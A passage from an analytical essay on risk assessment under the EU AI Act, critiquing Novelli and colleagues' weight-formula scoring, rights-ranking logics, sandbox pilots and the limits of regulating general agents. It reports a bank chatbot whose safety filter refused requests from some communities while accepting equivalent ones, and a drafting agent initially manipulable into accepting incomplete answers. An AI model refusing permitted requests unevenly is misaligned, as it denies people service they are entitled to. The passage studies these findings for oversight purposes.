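For the second stage, Novelli and colleagues start from a British safety principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the operator of a dangerous plant must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some risks are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and others are too small to require action. ALARP applies to the risks in between, where Novelli and colleagues place the Act's high-risk and limited-risk systems. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly treats bans as ALARP's intolerable zone and high-risk duties as its middle band.

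ALARP's standing in EU law is uncertain. The European Commission once sued the United Kingdom over a version of it in British workplace law. The Court of Justice dismissed the case without deciding whether the principle was compatible with the EU directive. Article 9 of the AI Act, as adopted, requires reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost.

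ALARP also leaves "grossly disproportionate" undefined. Cost-benefit analysis would normally compare prices, but there is no market price for equality or the right to a defence. The authors therefore turn to the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose proportionality test has the same three parts as the one in the 2023 column: suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense. Alexy's weight formula expresses only the last part, which for a ban on reoffending software asks whether the protection of defendants justifies the loss to public safety:

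Wx,y = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

- **Ix** is how strongly the risk category interferes with x, a value that the AI system serves, such as safety.
- **Wx** is the abstract weight of x, its importance apart from the case at hand.
- **Cy** is how important it is, in this scenario, to satisfy a competing value y, such as privacy.
- **Wy** is the abstract weight of y.
- **Wx,y** is the result, the concrete weight of x against y.

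The scale's values are 1, 2, 4 and 16. For Ix, these stand for the minimal, limited, high and unacceptable categories. For Cy, they stand for light, moderate, severe and major importance. The abstract weights take the same values. Novelli and colleagues consider a category appropriate if the result is between 1 and 4. A higher result suggests that the category is too strict, and a lower one that it is too lenient.

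In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) uses a scale of 1, 2 and 4 and a different threshold. If the result is above 1, the value suffering the interference prevails and the interference is unjustified; if it is below 1, the interference is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves room for discretion.

Two German constitutional cases show the difference. Health warnings on tobacco interfere lightly with the producers' freedom (1), and the health reasons for them are weighty (4). The result is 1/4, and the constitutional court found the warnings plainly constitutional. In the other case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer", and a lower court awarded him damages. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free expression (4) and the insult a moderate injury at most (2). The result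 is at least 2, and the court rejected damages for that phrase.

Under the 2024 range, the damages would pass and the tobacco warnings would fail as too lenient. When abstract weights are equal, no result on Alexy's basic scale can exceed 4, so the range would accept every interference he considers excessive. The upper limit reflects ALARP, which lets costs exceed benefits unless the excess is gross. The lower limit adds a check for weak protection. Both limits might be sensible policies, but Alexy's theory supports neither. The authors say only that the range is reasonable given their numbers.

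### The reoffending case reworked

Novelli and colleagues assume that the reoffending software falls into the unacceptable category. They give safety an abstract weight of 4 and the interference a score of 16. The competing value is criminal culpability, whose abstract weight and concrete importance are both 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, just inside the range, so the ban passes. They add that a less significant competing value could change the outcome. If either 4 in the denominator were a 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would fail.

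The published calculation mistakenly describes 16 as the interference of the high-risk category, which scores 4 on the paper's own scale. It also treats safety as the value that suffers, then switches to legal certainty. The table below, which is not in the paper, repeats the calculation for all four categories.

| Category | Ix | Result with both culpability values at 4 | Result with one of them at 2 |
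|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 16 | 4 (passes) | 8 (fails) |
| High | 4 | 1 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 (fails) | 1 (passes) |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.5 (fails) |

With the original values, both a ban and high-risk status pass, so the formula gives a regulator little help with the most important decision, whether to ban the system or permit it under conditions. The paper does present the formula as a check on the category from the matrix, and a check need not produce a unique answer. Alexy's threshold would separate the two options, since the ban, at 4, would be unjustified and high-risk status, at 1, would be a stalemate. The necessity test might settle the matter, because a ban is unnecessary if high-risk duties protect defendants equally well, but the paper does not apply that test to the case.

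The scale doubles at each step up to 4, then skips 8 and goes to 16. But the paper's two abstract examples use 8 for the importance of the competing value, as does an earlier preprint, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The first example, (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, passes. Replacing the 8 with 16 gives 2, which also passes, but replacing it with 4 gives 8, which fails. The second example, (4 × 4) / (8 × 16) = 1/8, fails with either replacement.

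For simplicity, the 2024 method also omits the part of Alexy's formula that multiplies each side by the reliability of the evidence: 1 if it is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. This is a serious drawback because the harms of AI are often uncertain. Suppose it is certain that a ban would interfere with safety, but only plausible that the software threatens culpability. The denominator halves, the result rises from 4 to 8, and the ban fails.

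The 2023 draft banned predictions of reoffending based on personality traits and characteristics, including a person's location and past criminal behaviour. The adopted Act divides such predictions between the prohibited and high-risk categories. Article 5(1)(d) bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Annex III lists law enforcement tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk when the assessment is not based solely on profiling. A court's tool might instead come under the entry on the administration of justice. The category therefore depends partly on the evidence behind the prediction, which is closer to a scenario-based approach than the draft was. The formula does not capture this distinction, because it passes both categories on the same inputs.

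### Three proposed uses

Novelli and colleagues first suggest that the EU build the method into the rules that implement the Act. The Commission, perhaps through its AI Office, would list the main drivers, the extrinsic risks and the abstract weights of the values for each field in Annex III. National authorities would then assess individual scenarios. The method could also help the Commission decide whether a new use is as risky as those already on the list, a comparison that Article 7 requires. Novelli and colleagues consider this first use of the method the least practicable of the three they propose, because the Act is built on product-safety law and the legislative process was already far advanced.

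They consider the other two more feasible. One is to let deployers contest high-risk status by showing that their system poses no significant risk. They would extend this option even to banned systems. The exemption in Article 6(3) of the adopted Act is much narrower. It covers only certain limited tasks, so a low score could support a claim only for a system that performs one of them. It never covers systems that profile people, whatever their score.

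The method's remaining use is in the internal risk management that Article 9 requires for high-risk systems. Firms must identify known and foreseeable risks, consider misuse, learn from data collected after the system goes on sale, and choose measures to reduce the risks. The scenario method would give them a common vocabulary for these steps. For example, considering hazards and existing safeguards would help them judge what is foreseeable, and the proportionality test would help them choose between measures.

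The paper assigns the Article 9 duty to deployers. In the adopted Act it falls on providers, because Article 16 makes them responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. Teichmann also names providers, while Gasiola and colleagues refer to providers and deployers together. The difference affects how well the method would work, because a provider knows the model and the training data but may not know how well the judges in a particular court understand statistics or how much discrimination local defendants already face. The provider would therefore have to score typical scenarios, based on the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Deployers could use the method, as the paper also suggests, for the impact assessment that Article 27 requires from some of them.

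### Can rights share a scale?

Critics of balancing have long objected that rights have no common measure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that, without rational standards, weighing is done either arbitrarily or out of unreflective habit. Alexy replies that judges compare how much an insult and a sum of money each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. This shared viewpoint, together with a rough scale, makes comparison possible. The numbers only illustrate the judgements, which must be justified separately. Alexy also warns against fine gradations, because lawyers sometimes struggle to tell even a light interference from a serious one.

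Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to EU rights in advance and that attempts to rank them strictly have failed. They say that they use numbers for clarity and that an assessor could compare the same values without them. They cite the economist Amartya Sen for the view that people can choose rationally between things that lack a common measure. In some of their later work, they rank rights without numbers.

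This reply defends the idea of balancing better than it defends the 2024 range. If the numbers are only illustrations, it is hard to see why a result of 4 should pass and 8 should fail. A commentary in a legal journal, *On Apples and Oranges* (2013), notes that the legal scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff, whom Alexy cites for the objection, questioned where the scale comes from, not whether comparison is possible. He thought the scale should not depend on the judges' personal preferences. The 2024 paper would have the Commission set the abstract weights, although it also says that compulsory weights are impossible. These positions are consistent only if authorities may depart from the Commission's figures.

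That freedom strengthens another objection, that national authorities would reach different results and undermine the uniform protection of rights in the EU. Rotolo and his co-authors reply that accurate assessment must take context into account. The Commission would supervise the authorities, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision. In the preprint, they add that people who dislike such variation might prefer to keep all assessments at EU level or create an EU body to harmonise them.

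Sensitivity to context can justify different results for different facts, but two authorities might also score the same facts differently. If one scores the importance of culpability at 4 and the other at 2, the ban on reoffending software passes in one country and fails in the other. The Court of Justice could correct this, but probably only years later.

### Other ways to grade harm to rights

The impact assessment template in Mantelero (2024), *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, relies less on arithmetic than the 2024 scoring method. Its three blocks cover planning and identifying risks, analysing them, and managing them. The assessor asks whether the task needs AI at all, both at the outset and at the end, once the likely effects are clear. For a court, one alternative to software that predicts reoffending might be a better-staffed probation service. The scoring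 method's necessity test compares only risk categories, so it would not cover that option.

Mantelero grades the impact on rights as low, medium, high or very high. These grades rank impacts without specifying how much worse one is than another. There is no exact measure of how far a credit-scoring system, for example, discriminates against a group. Mantelero is also wary of weighting many public values against each other, because this requires a benchmark and the values may change with the context. Questionnaires can help describe a system, but Mantelero doubts that they can capture its context, especially if they are automated. Experts therefore have to choose the relevant questions and judge the answers. This approach avoids false precision, but it provides no threshold for deciding when a harm to one right outweighs a benefit to another, which is the problem the weight formula was meant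 to solve.

Gasiola and colleagues cite the 2024 method as one way to formalise balancing and grade severity. They also favour ordered grades, combined with a balancing exercise that considers the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. Their main worry is "risk hacking", in which a firm picks the method that gives it the lowest score. A firm could collect little data on harm, then report a likelihood of zero because it has observed none. They suggest requiring estimates under several definitions of probability. This precaution would also suit the 2024 method, particularly when a firm uses the method to contest its own high-risk status. They also note that the Commission has still not presented a specific method for calculating risk under the Act.

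Some other researchers have discussed the method, but nobody appears to have published a field test of it. In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe it favourably as a way to make regulatory responses more precise and adaptable, but report no application of it. They observe that current approaches to AI risk assessment are often theoretical or confined to one field. A basic trial would give several assessors the same scenario and compare the categories they choose.

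## From scores to ranked rights and compliance rules

The 2024 method assigns numbers to rights and risk categories, although its authors say an assessor could do without them. Rotolo and Governatori had already used the operator ⊗ to rank duties and their remedies without numbers. In *Automating Business Process Compliance for the EU AI Act* (2023), Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo apply it to the AI Act. They want to standardise and automate the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was later included in the Act as Article 27.

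### Checking a process and its effects

The first layer of the assessment covers whether a system's use complies with the obligations that apply to it, and the second covers whether that use harms fundamental rights. The results can differ. For example, a bank that loses a required log breaches a duty without harming any loan applicant. A bank can also follow every procedure and still turn away more applicants from one ethnic group.

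The compliance layer reuses Governatori and Rotolo's method for checking business processes. A process complies fully if every path through it is free of norm violations, and partially if at least one path is.

Many AI systems have no process model to check. Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo suggest using process mining to reconstruct one from the logs that the Act requires high-risk systems to keep. But Article 27 requires the assessment before first use, so the logs would have to come from tests or an earlier deployment. They would also record only the paths the system had taken, while full compliance concerns every path it could take.

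The paper describes this method without encoding any article of the Act. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) encoded the prohibitions in Article 5 and several fallback duties in other deontic logics, and automated provers reasoned correctly about their sample cases. One fallback duty, in Article 20, requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act. Ranking conformity first and corrective action second with ⊗ does not seem to capture this duty fully, because the duty depends on what the provider has reason to believe, and a system can break the rules without anyone suspecting it. Lawniczak and Benzmüller list deadlines and vague phrases such as "strictly necessary" as obstacles to encoding the whole Act.

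For the rights layer, Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo use the operator ⊗ to rank values under stated conditions. In v1 ⊗ v2, v1 has priority, but v2 is preferred if the context demotes v1. They also sketch a score for each context, in which the value in place x of a ranking adds 1/x if the context promotes it and subtracts 1/x if the context demotes it. A context is acceptable if its score is the highest available or exceeds a threshold, which they do not set.

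### Scenarios and the rights they affect

Ferrigno, Rotolo, Jose Miguel Angel Garcia Godinez, Novelli and Giovanni Sartor develop the rights layer in their 2025 chapter, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. They argue that checking only for breaches of obligations measures harm to rights indirectly, and they want a direct measure as well.

The assessor starts from the system's purpose and divides it into deployment scenarios. A hospital booking system, for example, might search for free slots, retrieve a patient's appointments or book a new one. For each scenario, the assessor lists the features, obligations and rights involved, marks which rights the scenario promotes or demotes, and ranks them if they conflict. General-purpose AI needs an extra level of division. A model that generates legal texts might serve judges or legislators, and its use by judges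 divides further into summarising cases, retrieving them and predicting judgments.

The chapter's example is a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships:

| Scenario | Rights promoted | Rights demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Students consent; the system stores minimal data | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None |
| No consent; transparent system; only low income counts | Social assistance | Privacy |
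| No consent; transparent system; only academic performance counts | Merit | Privacy |

The table shows the trade-offs, but choosing between them requires a ranking, which the example does not give. The scenarios are also not directly comparable, since the first specifies how the university handles data but not who gets the money.

The ranking comes from definitional balancing, a term from constitutional law. A court that balances case by case decides only which right prevails in the dispute before it. In definitional balancing, the court also states the conditions under which that right prevails, as a rule for later cases. One of the chapter's examples could be written as:

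- life_threatening ⇒ health ⊗ data_protection

The rule is defeasible, so new facts can overturn it. In the chapter's discussion of facial recognition in public spaces, privacy is the default. Public safety can limit it if the system helps reduce crime, less intrusive measures would not suffice, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Evidence that the system targets minorities can then defeat that justification.

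Such rules would help with a weakness of the 2024 method, under which two authorities could score the same facts differently. If both applied the same ranking rule and agreed on the facts, they would get the same result. Whoever writes the rule still has to judge proportionality, but only once, and others can inspect that judgement.

Given a ranking, Ferrigno and colleagues offer three rules for choosing a right:

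- If the scenario does not demote the first right, choose it.
- If the scenario demotes the first right, choose the second.
- After choosing a right, also choose any lower-ranked right that does not conflict with it.

### The pandemic example and its score

Suppose a developer needs to train an AI system quickly to stop a lethal pandemic, and uses clinical data without the patients' consent. The chapter ranks privacy above public health in this scenario:

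- pandemic, ¬consent ⇒ privacy ⊗ public_health

The scenario demotes privacy and promotes public health, so the second choice rule selects public health. A stray negation in the chapter's second version of the example suggests that privacy is not demoted, but the accompanying text confirms that it is.

This result depends less on the pandemic than it seems to, because the choice rule selects public health once the developer has overridden privacy, whether or not that was justified. A shop that tracked its customers without consent could use the same rule to move from privacy to its freedom to conduct a business, if someone had ranked the two in that order. The safeguard therefore has to be in the ranking rule, whose author must decide which rights can serve as a fallback and under what conditions.

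The chapter also defines a score for the impact on rights. A right ranked x in a list of y rights has the value y/x. The assessor adds this value if the right is chosen and subtracts it if the right is demoted in the scenario. The chapter does not score its pandemic example, but this method gives −1. Public health is second of two and chosen, so it adds 2/2 = 1, while privacy is first of two and demoted, so it subtracts 2/1 = 2.

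According to the chapter, legal risk is minimal when the developer designs the system for the set of scenarios with the highest total score. Because the scores are added together, the best set contains every scenario with a positive score and none with a negative one. If all the scores are negative, it contains only the scenario closest to zero. Suppose the developer could also train the system on data from patients who consent. With the same ranking and no conflict between the rights, that scenario scores 2 + 1 = 3. Adding the pandemic scenario would reduce the total to 2, so the minimisation rule excludes it, even though public health was adopted in that scenario under the choice rule.

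The choice rule determines which right to favour once a scenario occurs, and the minimisation rule determines which scenarios to design for. But a health ministry would find the combination unhelpful. The minimisation rule has no penalty for leaving out a scenario, so the lives that a quickly trained system might save do not count against doing so.

The score also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the assessor adds rights below public health that the scenario does not affect. The penalty for demoting privacy grows with each addition, and the total depends on whether the third choice rule also selects the added rights:

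| Rights in the list | Privacy | Public health | Total if the added rights are not chosen | Total if they are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −4 | +2 | −2 | +0.33 |
| 5 | −5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +1.42 |

The third rule selects them if they do not conflict with public health. Two irrelevant rights are then enough to make the score positive, and the minimisation rule would keep the scenario. A firm could therefore get a better result by padding its list. The 2023 score is harder to manipulate this way because it gives credit only for values that the context promotes.

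Likelihood and severity do not affect the score either. A system that might expose one patient's record in ten years loses as many points for demoting privacy as a system that publishes every record. Ferrigno and colleagues keep likelihood and severity in a separate first step, taken from the earlier papers, but do not say how that step should affect the ranking or the score. They describe the rules as heuristics and leave a full formal system and its algorithms to later work.

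Two conference posters from 2025 pursue that aim. According to the University of Bologna, Ferrigno and Rotolo presented a semantic model in *Bridging AI Risk Assessment and Rights Promotion and Protection* at the deontic logic conference DEON. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act*, a three-page paper by Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues (2025), introduces DLRisk, a framework in Defeasible Deontic Logic that ranks rights, derives demotions from facts, and detects collisions between rights and deployment contexts.

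### Agents and regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox could provide the realistic cases that these models lack. The Act defines it as a controlled environment where a provider can develop and test a system for a limited time under a national authority's oversight. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* explains that the provider follows an agreed plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. Providers may still choose not to take part. Ahern (2025) points out that participation is voluntary, a sandbox cannot relax the law, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, while firms may also worry about confidentiality.

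EUSAiR is an EU-coordinated project that helps member states develop sandboxes, and it has funded some of Rotolo's work, including the 2025 chapter. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), which Rotolo co-wrote, describes one of the project's pilots. The Italian start-up Covenance had built an AI agent that works through a checklist with users and drafts the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. EUSAiR's legal experts acted as the national authority and classified the system as not high-risk, which left mainly transparency duties. Covenance still asked for tests of accuracy and robustness.

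The testers compared the American language model behind the agent with a European one in English, Italian and French. They also tried to make the agent accept incomplete answers. Performance differed significantly between languages, and the agent was initially vulnerable to manipulation. The results did not justify switching to the European model, but Covenance added safeguards and agreed to test in every language it would use. The trial was also limited because no GDPR specialist took part, so the testers had to assume what a correct answer was. Covenance paid the full cost of running the models, which restricted the number of tests.

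The pilot used legal discussion and benchmarks and did not rank rights or score impact, so it does not test the model from the 2025 chapter. It does bear on the 2023 compliance paper, in which Novelli and colleagues reject machine learning for automating impact assessments, partly because such a tool could itself be a high-risk system that needs its own assessment. Covenance's agent does a similar job for data protection, and the experts did not consider it high-risk. The other reason for avoiding machine learning, that its results are hard to explain, still stands.

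Covenance's agent follows a fixed checklist. More autonomous agents break a goal into steps, revise their plans, use software tools and coordinate with other agents. Their risks may also change after deployment. Rotolo, Governatori and four colleagues addressed such systems in *Computing Compliance Procedures of Agentic AI Systems in AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026).

Buscemi and colleagues summarise two related 2026 papers by Imane Hmiddou, Rotolo and others. *A Functional Taxonomy for Agentic AI* grades systems on six characteristics: intended purpose, deployment scenario, ability to learn, detachment from human supervision, task management and level of interaction. *Risk Management for Agentic AI* proposes a qualitative threshold, "Augmented Algorithmic Agency", and treats learning, tool use and coordination between agents as risk multipliers. Providers of systems above the threshold might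 have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements in different ways. Nobody yet knows whether the same threshold suits every sector. Buscemi and colleagues hope to find out through repeated assessments.

### Who writes and ranks the rules

Novelli, Governatori and Rotolo name three possible sources for a ranking of values, which are the developers of the assessment software, the public register of AI systems, and legal practice. A software company could set the order of privacy and efficiency for hundreds of clients, some of whom would choose the company because of its ranking. A register records which systems exist, which is weak evidence of how their effects should be balanced. Court decisions have more authority, but few of them concern AI. Hartman, Todorova and Kuiper, who evaluated 46 sandbox pilot cases and held five workshops with Nordic AI networks, argue that sandbox methods need participation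 and procedures for resolving disputes. Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 chapter includes a procedure for affected people to contest a ranking.

Deciding which rights a system demotes also takes local knowledge. In another pilot described by Buscemi and colleagues, researchers tested a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for bias. They expanded their initial list of seven demographic categories to eleven, and the customer service team sketched more than a hundred test cases. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter refused some requests from certain communities while accepting equivalent ones from others. An assessor working from the legal text alone would probably have recorded no effect on non-discrimination.

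Then somebody has to translate the law into rules. Experienced coders manage only four or five pages a day, according to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. The team, which included Governatori, asked several language models to translate an Australian telecommunications code's provisions on customer complaints. It compared the results with an expert translation of 52 rules:

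| Set-up | Rules generated | Full matches | Share of generated rules that matched | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all provisions in one prompt | 36 | 29 | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on other provisions | 45 | 36 | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| o3, one provision at a time | 57 | 36 | 63.2% | 69.2% |

The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time. Some of the mismatches were legitimate rules that the experts had left out, so the figures somewhat understate the quality of the models' output. The most damaging errors were inconsistent names. The experts used resolvable15Days throughout, but most models switched between variants such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. A reasoning program treats these as unrelated facts, so a conclusion under one name never triggers a rule that uses another. The study omitted priorities between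 rules because the provisions contained few, but they are essential for the AI Act, where exceptions and rankings of rights depend on them.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But better models cannot remove disagreement among human experts. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed in substance on about 3% of the rules. After settling on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on 26% to 53%. An encoding is therefore an interpretation, and a model that perfectly reproduced one expert's version would still differ from the others'.

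In one practical arrangement, a language model does the reading and a rule engine draws the conclusions. In *Beyond checklists*, Bernabei, Bramante and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of this for regulatory sandboxes, using Catala, a programming language for legislation. Its reasoning is open to inspection, as the 2023 paper required, but a mistake in the model's reading would still affect the verdict.

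### Agents without a fixed purpose

All this work assumes that an assessor can describe in advance what a system will do. Faroldi, who directs a centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia, argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026) that this is impossible for sufficiently general agents. In his view, the Act treats AI as a product, and assessing a product's risk requires a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms with known probabilities and severities.

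A general agent lacks all of these. Its purpose is to do whatever the user wants, and a narrower description would be false. It can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, so nobody can list the misuses. It also changes its surroundings by sending emails or moving money, which alters the probability and severity of harm. Faroldi thinks the Act's rules for general-purpose models have the same defect, because they also require the provider to foresee harms. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs does not solve the problem when individually harmless actions combine to cause damage.

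For agents in restricted settings, Faroldi proposes measuring the probability that they will violate defined constraints. For general agents, he proposes "normative governance", under which developers design agents to treat legal norms as reasons for action, much as the law expects of people. But he also says that an agent's behaviour cannot reliably show whether it has accepted a norm or merely complies with it, so a regulator would struggle to verify the acceptance on which this approach depends. The law can also hold a provider liable for an agent's actions without treating the agent as a subject of law.

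The Bologna group's work addresses part of the criticism. The 2025 chapter replaces a single purpose with families of scenarios, and its qualitative rankings do not need probabilities. The 2023 compliance method checks whole sequences of tasks, so it could detect a harmful combination of harmless steps if a norm prohibited the result. The 2026 robot-arm study comes close to Faroldi's proposal for restricted settings because it measured how often an agent broke defined rules, though only on a small grid.

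The problem of foreseeability remains, because somebody still has to list the scenarios and record the effects of each task. If an agent takes a step that nobody has described, the checker has no facts from which to derive a violation. Buscemi and colleagues recommend continuous testing and a record of each agent's goals, plans and tool calls, which would help investigators reconstruct such a step afterwards. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Yasaman Yousefi, Marco Billi and Rotolo argue that human oversight under the Act may require a technical guarantee that people can pause, redirect or shut down an agent. People could use these controls without predicting the agent's next step, but someone would have to notice in time that the agent had gone wrong.
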